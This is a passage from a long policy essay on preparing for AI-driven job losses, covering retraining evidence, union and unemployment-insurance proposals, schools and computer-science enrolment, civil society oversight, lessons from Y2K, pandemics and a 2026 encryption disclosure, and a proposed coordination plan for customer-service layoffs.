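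Competition also makes it harder for employers to fund retraining. The $52 million for retraining comes to $130 for each of the insurer's 400,000 policyholders, and a rival that dismissed its own clerks without helping them could charge less. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan expects competition to force companies to use AI more fully. He still wants companies to do much of the retraining, because they know best which new jobs their staff could do.

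Rajan suggests a tax credit for training, a third of which companies could claim for each year the worker stays employed, even at another company. If the credit covered a $15,000 course in full, the insurer could claim $5,000 a year for three years, including any years the clerk worked at a hospital. This would remove most of the loss when trained staff leave, and it would reward courses that lead to jobs rather than those that only enroll people. Rajan adds that governments could let companies use the credit only against a tax on AI tokens. The insurer could then claim far too little, because the House bill would tax its AI spending by $240,000 a year, enough for only 48 clerks' credits.

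Employers can also pay into a common fund, so that a company that hires another's trainees has helped pay for their training. Union contracts require many American hospitals and nursing homes to contribute to the 1199SEIU Training and Employment Funds. Center for American Progress' *How To Support Health Care Workers Amid AI Disruption* presents these funds as a useful model for a changing industry. A cruder solution is a contract that makes staff repay the cost of training if they leave. This protects the employer but can trap a worker in a bad job, and California has banned most such contracts since January 2026.

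### Does retraining work?

Retraining has helped some displaced workers a great deal and others hardly at all. Two evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition, reached opposite conclusions. The official evaluation, which D'Amico and Schochet summarised in 2012, compared participants with similar unemployed people who had not taken part. Four years after losing their jobs, participants were earning about $3,300 a year less than the comparison group, and the programme's estimated net cost to society was about $54,000 per participant.

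In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), the economist Benjamin Hyman used a more convincing method. Some officials who decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified for help were more lenient than others, so whether a group qualified depended partly on luck. Using records of about 300,000 workers, Hyman found that those who qualified earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. If AI keeps changing what employers need, workers may have to retrain more than once.

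Another large American study, *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson and colleagues, 2017), randomly varied the help people received at job centres in 28 areas. Individual help from staff, such as career advice, raised earnings. Offering money for training as well did not raise them further within 30 months. This is a good reason to fund advisers before courses. But it's weaker evidence against training than it seems, because many people in the comparison groups found training elsewhere, and those who took long courses had little time to benefit.

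The return on retraining also depends on the subject studied. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005) studied displaced workers in Washington State and estimated that a year at a community college raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Technical courses raised them much more, and other courses only slightly. For a clerk who could otherwise earn $35,000, a 13% rise is $4,550 a year. If she paid $15,000 for a course and gave up a year's pay to take it, she would need eleven years to recover the $50,000. This might suit her at 35, but at 58 she would probably do better with wage insurance and help finding a job.

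The best results come from programmes that train people for particular jobs with local employers. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed randomised trials of four such programmes and found lasting earnings gains of about a tenth to more than a third. One of them, Year Up, gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of training and a six-month internship. It raised earnings by around $7,000 a year and cost about $28,000 per person, of which employers paid more than half. Year Up might help graduates who can't find a first office job. But these programmes select their applicants carefully and mostly serve people on low wages, so a programme for 800 experienced clerks might achieve less.

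There seems to be no published randomised trial of retraining for people who lost their jobs to AI. The closest study is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), which used 1.6 million records from federal job programmes between 2012 and 2023. It compared trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI with similar people who had received only help with job searches. The trainees benefited, but about 25% less than trainees from less exposed occupations. Those who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. Most of these people lost their jobs before ChatGPT existed, so the study can't show how people displaced by AI would fare. But it is evidence against the common advice that everyone at risk should train for a job in AI.

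### Alone and together

A worker acting alone can take small steps now and postpone expensive ones. The clerk can learn to use the agents, update her CV, build up savings and find out which local employers are hiring. She could then decide which events would justify giving up her salary to retrain, such as the insurer no longer replacing people who leave, or the agents handling most ordinary claims in a trial. A developer's prediction alone is a poor reason to do so, because it gives her no information about her employer's plans.

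But her efforts can't change the number of jobs. If all 1,200 clerks become expert at supervising agents, the insurer will still need only 400 of them. Individual training mainly affects who stays. To influence how many stay and what happens to the rest, workers can jointly demand earlier notice, slower automation, severance pay or a share of the gains, and they can strike if the employer refuses.

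Las Vegas hotel workers won such terms in 2023. Under the Culinary Union's contracts with the large casino companies, a worker whose job is eliminated by technology or AI receives $2,000 for each year of service. If the insurer's clerks had the same contract and averaged ten years of service, the insurer would owe the 800 about $16 million, half of its first year's gain. In 2025, after a strike of almost eleven months, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA reached an agreement with video game companies. Like the Culinary contracts, it doesn't ban AI, but it requires a performer's consent before a company makes a digital replica of them. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike, so a company can't use their replicas to break it.

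Workers have more influence if they act before the employer buys the system. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that telling staff about software shortly before installing it gives them no real say, and that unions should bargain over its design and introduction. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to prove that this always happens, but the result is evidence that consultation doesn't have to make AI less useful.

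Unions can't speak for everyone. Their own members disagree about AI, and *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes ordinary members opposing leaders who have embraced it. A union may also accept a hiring freeze to protect its current members, which hurts people looking for their first job. Most American workers have no union. According to *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026), membership has fallen from about a third of the workforce in the mid-twentieth century to about a tenth.

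### Solidarity Insurance

Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist, proposes rebuilding unions and unemployment insurance together. Under his plan, unions and other certified worker organisations would run "worker choice" funds alongside the states' existing ones. Workers could direct payroll contributions to one of these funds and get benefits, retraining and help finding a job from it. Employers, workers and the federal government would finance the funds, and nobody would have to leave the state system.

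The model is the Ghent system, in which unions help run unemployment insurance. Denmark, Sweden and Finland have versions of it and far higher union membership than the US. Hertel-Fernandez expects contact with the funds to lead more Americans to join unions, and the unions to steer people into better jobs. A fuller version of the plan, PERI's *Solidarity Insurance*, would pay 60% of previous wages for at least six months. A clerk who had earned $50,000 a year would receive $15,000 over six months. The plan would also cover freelancers, people seeking their first job, strikers, and people who quit because AI had made their working conditions much worse.

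Cost is one of the main objections. PERI cites estimates that similar reforms would raise employers' average contributions from about 0.6% of wages to about 2% in good economic times. For a clerk earning $50,000, that is a rise from $300 to $1,000 a year. The insurer would pay these contributions for every clerk but not for any AI agent, so the plan would slightly increase the incentive to automate, which Rajan wants governments to remove. PERI's version would also tax AI platforms to fund an extra layer of benefits, which could offset some of this effect.

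Critics may also object to giving public money to organisations that campaign in elections. American Compass' *A proposal for channeling labor resources away from politics* would let worker organisations provide benefits and training but exclude them from politics, arguing that a political agenda divides workers. Hertel-Fernandez's plan would let anyone who disliked a union's politics stay with the state fund, though taxpayers who disliked those politics would still contribute to the federal subsidy. He reports that at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments on both sides, but an organisation that promotes the idea conducted the poll with the research firm Blue Rose.

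The funds might also struggle to pay benefits and find people jobs. A fund whose members are mostly claims clerks could face thousands of claims for benefits at once if several insurers adopted the same AI agents, so it would need money from a larger pool. A union that had never operated in the town would have to hire advisers and find employers before it could place anyone. The retraining programmes with the best results worked closely with employers, including non-union ones, whereas a union fund might favour jobs in workplaces where the union has members. Insured workers also might not join unions. Finland has had a large independent fund since the 1990s, and many people insure themselves through it without joining a union.

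Congress could improve unemployment benefits without involving unions. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would set national minimum standards and extend benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. This would be simpler and would reach people in towns without a union, but it would give workers no more influence over how their employers use AI.

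States could also test part of the idea before letting a union manage the money. The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Benefits administration* reports that a coalition in Maine that includes 160 unions helped thousands of people apply for unemployment benefits and find other support. The federal grants for such projects were temporary, but states can pay for their own. A state could compare towns with and without this help to see whether displaced workers claimed more of the benefits they were owed and found better jobs.

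## What can be expected of schools, universities and civil society?

Schools and universities have to decide what to teach long before anyone can know which skills employers will want. A child who starts school in 2026 could finish a four-year degree in 2043, while the developers' best-known forecasts end around 2030. In March 2026, Brown University's president, Christina Paxson, told a meeting of university leaders at Stanford that "none of us know" what students will need for the job market in 10, 20 or 30 years, though they had to think hard about it (Fortune, 2026).

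Educators and other experts have suggested four main answers: teaching pupils to use AI, giving them broad knowledge and judgement, spreading education over a lifetime in shorter courses, and preparing pupils for lives in which paid work matters less.

### Teaching pupils to use AI

Governments have done more about schools than about universities or civil society. In June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, presented an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools (European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*). Its 22 competences combine knowledge, skills and attitudes, and cover matters such as privacy and misinformation throughout (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform). The framework will help shape an AI literacy test in PISA 2029, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. The results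 will probably appear in 2030, after the date by which Hassabis expects AGI.

A framework sets out what pupils should learn, but it isn't evidence that the lessons work. Most trials so far have instead tested whether using AI helps pupils learn ordinary subjects. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 800 papers for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* and found only 20 with strong causal evidence, none of which measured the effect on pupils in American schools. Students did better at maths practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but results were mixed when researchers tested them without it. Tutoring tools that led students through the reasoning were more promising than general chatbots that gave answers.

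By November the same group had 52 such papers, and five of the new ones covered pupils in American schools (AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026)). Meltzer (2026) reports in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know* that the benefits still went mainly to teachers, who saved time and gave better feedback. As her title suggests, students' motivation can change when they learn that a teacher used AI. More enthusiastic conclusions tend to come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Sawchuk (2026) reports in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* that a review found these meta-analyses deeply flawed.

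School systems have had to set policies on generative AI without good evidence, and their policies differ. New York City and Los Angeles moved to restrict it in classrooms in autumn 2026, while Miami-Dade had given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026).

Better evidence is coming slowly. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces randomised trials in English secondary schools for spring and summer 2027. In one, pupils will do six weeks of maths homework with either Gemini's guided mode or the usual support, then take a test in class. Another will compare guided chatbots, standard chatbots and no AI for science revision. The third will test what pupils remember from a biology lesson about three weeks later, and whether they can judge when to leave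 a task to AI. These trials should show whether AI helps or harms learning over a few weeks, but they can't show how it affects a child who uses it for thirteen years.

### Broad knowledge, shorter courses and life outside work

Paxson guessed that communication, critical thought and the fundamentals of a liberal education probably matter more now than learning to program in Java. The economist Jacob Light gives a reason for this in Education Next's *Higher Ed Has Withstood Past Innovative Shocks. AI Is Hitting Different*. Schools still teach arithmetic and spelling, though machines can do both, because children need them for harder kinds of thinking. Someone who has never learned to analyse data will struggle to tell whether AI has analysed it properly.

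Research on graduates' pay gives this view some support. *How IT Specialized Majors Pay Off* (Liu, 2024) cites studies finding that graduates of specialised degrees earn more at first, but that this advantage shrinks with experience. One explanation is that applied skills go out of date faster. This doesn't mean that general degrees pay better over a whole career, and the studies were done before AI could do much of the work of either group of graduates.

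A broad education is of little use if AI does the student's thinking. Light examined syllabuses from about 25 American universities and found that, up to the end of 2025, teachers had barely changed how much of the grade came from essays and problem sets done outside class. They had changed their grading sharply during the pandemic, when universities told them to teach online. In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that in courses where AI could do more of the graded work, students' grades were still about as closely linked to their earlier test scores as before. This is somewhat reassuring, because the link should weaken if AI were doing everyone's work equally well, but it could persist if the strongest students also got the most out of AI.

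Shorter courses depend less on long-range forecasts. Someone choosing a nine-month course needs to know what employers will want next year, while an 18-year-old choosing a four-year degree needs to know what employers will want from 2030 onwards. A university could let students take three years of study at 18 and the fourth later, when they need it. But adult retraining has a mixed record, and a 40-year-old with a mortgage can't easily go without pay for a year.

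Preparing people for a life with less paid work has the least evidence behind it. In *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, a collection of expert essays from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, Antoine Vergne argues that people should learn to separate their self-worth from employment and find meaning in creativity, care and contributing to others. This would be hard to test, since the society it prepares people for doesn't exist yet. Music, sport and volunteering are worthwhile even if everyone has a job, so a school that makes room for them loses little if work remains plentiful. But they don't replace lost wages, and Fernando Barrio, a law lecturer and another contributor, says that people need social protection as well as ways of coping.

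The right mix of training in current AI tools and general skills depends on the student's age. A 17-year-old who learns to use today's AI tools may need them at work within a year. A five-year-old will almost certainly never use those tools in a job, but under nearly any forecast will need to read well, handle numbers and notice a bad argument.

### Why fewer students are choosing computer science

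Many students are moving away from computing without waiting for their universities to act. In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at American four-year colleges and 12.3% at two-year colleges, according to *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, 2026). Enrolment in health subjects grew by 6.2% and 4.3% respectively, and total undergraduate enrolment by 0.6%. These figures may change, since only about 46% of institutions had submitted data (Palmer and Knott, 2026, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*). But this was the second large fall in a row, after a decline of 8.1% at four-year colleges in autumn 2025, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*.

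Fear of AI is an obvious explanation, and students mention it. In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 42% of bachelor's students surveyed in October 2025 said AI had made them think at least a fair amount about changing their major. The question didn't cover whether they wanted to move toward or away from AI, so some may have wanted to move closer to it. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), high school students reported that AI had made little difference to whether they wanted to study computing.

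Two analyses of enrolment by subject seem to conflict. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *College students are voting with their feet on AI* that Goldman Sachs found students were leaving the majors with the highest risk of displacement. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, found that enrolment in the degrees most exposed to AI was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, despite the drop in computer science.

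Much of the disagreement is about engineering, which has been growing. Eckhardt and Goldschlag count it as highly exposed because AI can help with many of an engineer's tasks, whereas Goldman treats it as fairly safe because AI is less likely to replace the engineer. A student who switches from computer science to engineering is therefore moving to a less exposed field by Goldman's measure but not by theirs. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's own data slightly support Goldman's view. Between 2024 and 2025, more exposed degrees tended to grow less, though the relationship was not quite statistically significant.

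Students could also be avoiding a weak job market, whatever its cause. The unemployment rate among recent computer science graduates was 7.0% in 2024, according to Federal Reserve figures that Skinner reports. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes young graduates' difficulties mainly to low hiring across the whole economy. Light, who also studied the enrolment figures, lists five possible causes of the fall that his data can't separate: the weak market for junior developers, doubts about the value of the degree, weaker preparation in maths, demographic changes linked to immigration, and the growth of data science as a rival subject.

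The decline among graduate students is even weaker evidence about AI. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that total enrolment in computer science master's programmes fell by about 26% in 2025, and lists visa and immigration problems among the likely reasons. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports that new graduate enrolment also fell by about 10% across science, engineering and health. Students avoiding jobs that AI might take would be unlikely to avoid nursing research too.

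An experiment could measure the effect of information about AI on students' choices better than enrolment figures can. Chuan et al. (2026), in *Adapting to AI*, plan to tell some students at a large state university how AI has changed different occupations, and then follow their choice of courses, majors and jobs. The results would not show how much such information contributed to the present fall in enrolment.

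### The cost of choosing wrongly

A student who avoids computer science because of a mistaken forecast could give up a lot of money. Cooper reports in *Should you still major in computer science?* that the median early-career computer science graduate earned $90,000 in 2024, compared with $55,000 for all recent graduates. The $35,000 gap overstates the typical loss, because many students who avoid the subject will choose other well-paid ones, and computer science may attract people who would earn more anyway.

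Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a programming student is considering a switch to engineering, where she could earn $75,000 a year. As a programmer, she would earn $90,000 if AI doesn't disrupt the job market and $60,000 if it does. If she thinks the chance of disruption is 30%, programming pays $81,000 on average and she should stay. At 60%, it pays $72,000 and she should switch. The two choices pay the same on average at 50%, so she needs an estimate of how likely disruption is more than a predicted date for it. She might reasonably switch at 40% if she couldn't manage on $60,000.

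The collapse of internet companies after 2000 shows what can happen to students who stay in IT degrees. Liu compared Swedish IT graduates with other graduates who had similar school grades. IT graduates' relative earnings started about 24% lower if they graduated during the bust rather than the boom. After ten years the gap was only about 6%, mostly because the bust-era graduates had found well-paid work outside the IT industry. This is encouraging, but the bust was temporary and hit one industry. AI could permanently reduce demand for programmers while also affecting the other office jobs they would turn to.

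The same bust also shows that students who avoid a field because they fear its jobs will disappear can miss a later boom. Roberts (2016), a Stanford computer scientist, writes that many Americans wrongly believed all technology jobs were about to move to countries such as India and China, which deepened the fall in enrolment. About 54,000 people earned computer science degrees in the US in 2005, and Wang, in *Why do so few people major in computer science?*, notes that the number stayed below that until 2014. It then more than doubled in ten years.

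Universities can make a similar mistake by cutting computing departments after two bad years. Students who start in 2026 will graduate in 2030, and if employers want more programmers by then, universities will need teachers. Roberts recalls that in the mid-1980s departments couldn't recruit enough staff to meet demand and had to limit enrolment. In the meantime, universities can publish recent graduates' jobs and pay every year, let students choose a major later, and teach AI in other subjects, as Colby College in Maine does, according to Fortune (2026).

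### What civil society can do that others can't or won't

Students and teachers can't check a developer's forecast themselves, and they have reason to distrust a company's assessment of its own work. Independent organisations can do some of the checking. METR, for example, criticised Anthropic's risk report for weaknesses that Anthropic was unlikely to have announced itself. Organisations such as the Forecasting Research Institute collect timelines from people who don't sell AI models. Those dates may be wrong too, but a school that hears only "2028" from developers should know that a panel of experts gave a median of 2050.

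Civil society can also report what governments would prefer not to disclose. The Global Index on Responsible AI, by Adams and colleagues, found credible evidence that 35 of the 135 governments studied had used AI in ways that posed an unacceptable risk to people's rights, a category that includes mass surveillance and social scoring. The index also counted 615 projects in which civil society organisations worked on responsible AI.

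The American non-profit Accelerate has commissioned independent tests of AI tools in classrooms and has promised to publish disappointing results as well as good ones. Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026) reports on LitLab, which listens to young children reading aloud, scores their accuracy and speed, and shows the teacher the results. Children in an Arkansas district whose teachers used LitLab gained two to three months of reading growth beyond the typical level. The study compared them with similar children but didn't assign teachers at random, so some of the gain may come from more enthusiastic teachers. Accelerate says that such a large effect over a short period needs further study.

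Other work is less visible because it happens locally. Unions can speak for their members, but the café owner in the town example and the graduate who has never had a job need someone else to speak for them, such as a tenants' group, a church or an advice charity. These groups often know who is in trouble before a government office does. In Maine, for example, unemployment benefits already existed, but many people needed help to claim them, and a coalition provided it.

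### Money, expertise and power

Some of the organisations that should be checking developers, or teaching people about their products, depend on those developers. Companies that METR studies give it access to their models and free use of them. The OECD and European Commission say the international AI literacy framework was supported by CodeAI, formerly Code.org, which has long taken donations from large technology companies. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union, announced a $23 million academy, funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to train 400,000 teachers in five years. That is less than $60 per teacher, but it could still give the companies considerable influence over how teachers see AI. It is also awkward to ask chatbot makers to pay for lessons on when not to use chatbots.

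Public money avoids this conflict but can create another. The Global Index assesses governments but relied largely on funding from the Canadian and British governments. It's more useful to ask whether an organisation has published something its funder disliked than whether its funding is entirely free of conflicts. METR has done this at least once. Several funders, multi-year grants and published contracts would make it easier for other organisations to do the same.

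Expertise is also spread unevenly. A few organisations can test the most capable models, while an advice charity in the insurer's town cannot judge whether an AI agent can process claims. Even specialists can mislead the public, as the flawed meta-analyses on AI in schools show. *We Need Research on AI in Schools* (Langreo, 2026) reports a call for the US government to fund better studies, which individual schools could not afford.

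Civil society also can't force anyone to act. METR, for example, couldn't publish the evidence that Anthropic had redacted. Adams and colleagues found working arrangements for civil society to take part in AI governance in only 36 of the 135 countries. Elsewhere, organisations can still campaign, sue or talk to journalists, but officials can ignore them until after harm has occurred.

Governments often ask schools and charities to prepare people for harms that governments themselves have done little to prevent. The Index found policies on retraining workers or improving their skills in 72 countries, nearly twice as many as had policies protecting workers. For children, 71 countries had a policy on AI literacy and 55 had one on children's rights, but only 27 of those 55 policies showed any sign of being carried out. Teaching a class how a chatbot might manipulate them is no substitute for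 regulation, because only a regulator can make the company change the chatbot.

Poor schools and towns have the fewest resources. Fesler and colleagues think AI could narrow the gaps between pupils, but they say this will depend partly on whether poorer districts can afford tools designed for education. If they can't, their pupils may have to rely on free general chatbots, which so far look less promising. In the insurer's town, ten hours of advice for each of the 800 dismissed clerks would cost $400,000 at an illustrative $50 an hour. That would be a huge sum for a local charity, but only about 1% of what the insurer gains in a year by replacing the clerks.

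## How can the separate duties be joined into one plan?

In the insurer's town, a charity could advise the 800 dismissed clerks, a college could retrain them, and a government could pay for both. But the government doesn't know when the layoffs are coming, and the insurer, which does know, doesn't have to tell anyone until 60 days beforehand. To join these duties into one plan, someone has to name who does each job, by when, and who takes over if they fail.

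### How shared responsibility fails

When several organisations could each deal with a problem, each may wait for another. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any of several organisations could warn the clerks at a cost to itself of 20, and a warning from any of them would be worth 100 to each. If n organisations all reason alike and each stays silent with probability q, they settle at the point where acting and waiting pay equally:

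100 − 20 = 100 × (1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so qⁿ⁻¹ = 0.2

The warning is less likely to be given when more organisations could give it. With two organisations, each stays silent with probability q = 0.2, so the chance that neither gives the warning is 4%. With six, q rises to about 0.72, and the chance that all six stay silent is about 14%.

Agreeing in advance who will act keeps organisations from waiting for one another, but a general appeal may not. In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks and called for "collective action", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A water company could agree with that call and still expect its software supplier to make the repairs, while the supplier waited for the water company to ask.

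Information also tends to stay with the organisation that collected it. The developer knows how well its agents handled claims in tests, the insurer knows it has stopped replacing clerks who leave, and the job centre knows that former clerks are taking longer to find work. Together these facts would be good evidence of coming layoffs, but the three organisations have no routine reason to share them.

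Even an organisation that knows what is coming may gain too little from preparing. Suppose the college could prepare a retraining course for $2 million and would earn $500,000 in fees, while the clerks, local shops and tax authorities would gain $5 million. The course is worth far more than it costs, but the college would lose $1.5 million by offering it.

Finally, there may be nobody to check whether a plan would work. A list of emergency contacts, for example, can look current even if the people on it left their jobs three years ago. Saeri and colleagues note that even well-understood risks can persist when responsibility is diffuse or falls on people who can do little about them.

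### Y2K: a clear fault with a fixed date

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer published warnings in the 1970s, but managers expected to replace the software in time and had little reason to pay for a repair that would benefit only their successors. Most organisations began serious work in the second half of the 1990s.

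In the United States, companies and agencies repaired their own systems at their own expense, and the government made it harder for them to hide a lack of progress. In 1998 President Clinton appointed John Koskinen to lead a small council that brought agencies and industries together. The White House budget office collected progress reports, congressional auditors checked them, and Congressman Stephen Horn publicly graded departments from A to F. Many lawyers were advising companies to say nothing about the fault, so Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits over what they disclosed. The federal government spent about $8.5 billion on its own systems, and the Commerce Department estimated total American spending at about $100 billion.

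Very little went wrong. One exception was in Sheffield, England, where a program miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results in screening for Down's syndrome. But countries and small firms that had done little to prepare also had few problems. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending was wasted and that many organisations should have just repaired whatever broke. His argument is persuasive for a shop's accounts but not for a hospital or a power station. Some latecomers also benefited from others' spending, because their suppliers sent them already-repaired software.

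Preparing for job losses from AI would be harder to coordinate than preparing for Y2K. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see what failed. A company that repaired its payroll system benefited from the repair, but an employer that replaces its staff with AI profits from the disruption. Y2K's fixed date also prevented endless postponement and allowed Koskinen's council to close in 2000. Public grades and legal protection for companies that share information could still work for AI, because neither depends on knowing the date.

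### Pandemics: an unknown date and neglected plans

Britain had a detailed strategy for an influenza pandemic, but it dated from 2011 and officials didn't keep it up to date. In October 2016 the government tested its preparations in a three-day exercise called Cygnus, which found that they could not cope with a severe pandemic and led to 22 recommendations. By June 2020, officials had completed only eight, partly because they also had to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal. The National Audit Office found that the Cabinet Office's crisis unit had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to that work. Some ministers replied that the work had also strengthened medical supply chains.

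California's medical reserve shows that maintenance can cost little compared with what it protects. In 2006 the state began spending more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and some 50 million protective masks. It cut funding for their upkeep in 2011, after the financial crisis, saving at most $5.8 million a year, the Los Angeles Times and Reveal reported in 2020. That was about 3% of the original cost. When COVID-19 arrived, the hospitals were gone and many of the remaining masks had expired.

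Other preparations worked. After a 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS, South Korea changed its law so that officials could approve tests quickly in an emergency, and they approved the first COVID-19 test on February 4, 2020. The US government ordered vaccines before trials had finished, accepting that some of the money might be wasted. Regulators authorised the first vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. In both cases, officials had settled who could decide or who would bear the loss before they knew how the crisis would turn out.

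AI plans are likely to go out of date faster than pandemic plans, because models change within months. Governments also have less right to early information about AI. International health rules require a country to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Countries don't always report promptly, but a developer has no comparable duty when its agents suddenly become able to do the work of a call centre.

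### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

An AI discovery in 2026 required several organisations to act together at short notice. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when their researchers discovered weaknesses in some widely used internet encryption. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had promptly told the US government and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

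According to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately since the summer with the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. The companies told both that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics.

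On December 3, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026). VandeHei also reported a request for a pause, and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. On December 8, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

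In their statement, the companies do not mention a pause, and they argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They also promised to move their systems to newer, unaffected encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

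Most of the people who will have to replace the affected encryption learned of the problem much later. The NSA issued its public warning on December 2, in an advisory to operators of national security systems (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing but couldn't share all the details (Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). Britain's cyber agency heard through classified channels from its American partner. When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, it referred the questions to the NSA (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). Countries without such channels may have learned of the problem from the news.

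The public warnings were also confusing. Two days before the advisory, Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical attack against the newer encryption. On the day of the advisory, eight large technology companies called for urgent upgrades, while the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to judge the danger, and cryptocurrency prices plunged, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026).

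Some secrecy was justified, since publishing the weaknesses would have helped attackers. VandeHei considers the cooperation smart and proactive. Vegter (2026), in *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is*, calls the scare overblown and worries more about the NSA's push to control research. The private warning was a success, because the companies told people who could act on it before the details became public. But the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't check their claim that they reported promptly.

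The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it can use weaknesses in encryption to spy. It once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. Hackers stole and published its tool for exploiting the flaw, and attackers then used the tool in 2017 for WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. There is no evidence that the NSA held back the 2026 warning for such a reason. But also telling an agency that doesn't spy, as the companies did, makes a warning harder to suppress.

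Nobody has fully settled who will pay for the upgrades or when everyone must finish them. The joint statement gives dates for the two companies' own systems but none for hospitals or small banks, and it doesn't offer to help with their costs. The developers at least had an obvious agency to tell, but a developer whose agents could replace call-centre staff would have no equivalent.

### A plan for rapid job losses in customer service

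Mengesha and colleagues point out that imagining a single crisis in detail is enough to show who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for it and what legal powers that agency would need. Suppose AI agents become able to resolve most customer service calls, and a quarter of the roughly 2.8 million customer service representatives in the US, or about 700,000 people, lose their jobs within a year. The table shows one way to divide the duties. The job losses and deadlines are illustrative.

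| Task | Who does it | Deadline | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the new ability | Developers report test results to the Department of Labor in confidence | Before they sell the agents | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs its own tests |
| Warn staff | Employers tell their workers and the state | 90 days before layoffs | The state labour department |
| Detect job losses | The Department of Labor combines payroll records, job advertisements and benefit claims | 30 days after losses begin | A Federal Reserve bank uses private payroll records |
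| Warn those who must help | The Department of Labor alerts states, colleges and unions | 7 days after detection | State labour departments alert one another |
| Decide | The Secretary of Labor releases help that Congress has approved in advance | 30 days after the warning | Help starts automatically |
| Pay | The Treasury uses a reserve to which employers and developers contribute | 14 days after the decision | States pay first and the Treasury repays them |
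| Deliver help | State offices pay benefits, while job centres and colleges advise and train | 21 days after the money arrives | Unions and charities with standby contracts |
| Audit | The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, checks a practice run and publishes missed deadlines | Every year, and six months after a real crisis | State auditors |

Much of this system already exists. Employers give notice of mass layoffs, states pay unemployment benefits, and the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes. Congress would have to require the developers' reports, lengthen the federal notice period, create the reserve and approve the help in advance.

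The deadlines allow up to 102 days between the start of the job losses and the arrival of help. Until then, people who qualified could live on ordinary unemployment benefits. If help started automatically, without waiting for the Secretary's decision, the delay would fall to 72 days. The developers' reports could shorten it further by letting states and colleges begin preparing before the first layoffs.

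Substitutes matter because help arrives only if every step works. Five steps lie between detecting the job losses and delivering help. If each has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all five work is only 59%. If each step also has a substitute that works 70% of the time, the chance that the step or its substitute works is 97%, and the chance of completing all five rises to 86%.

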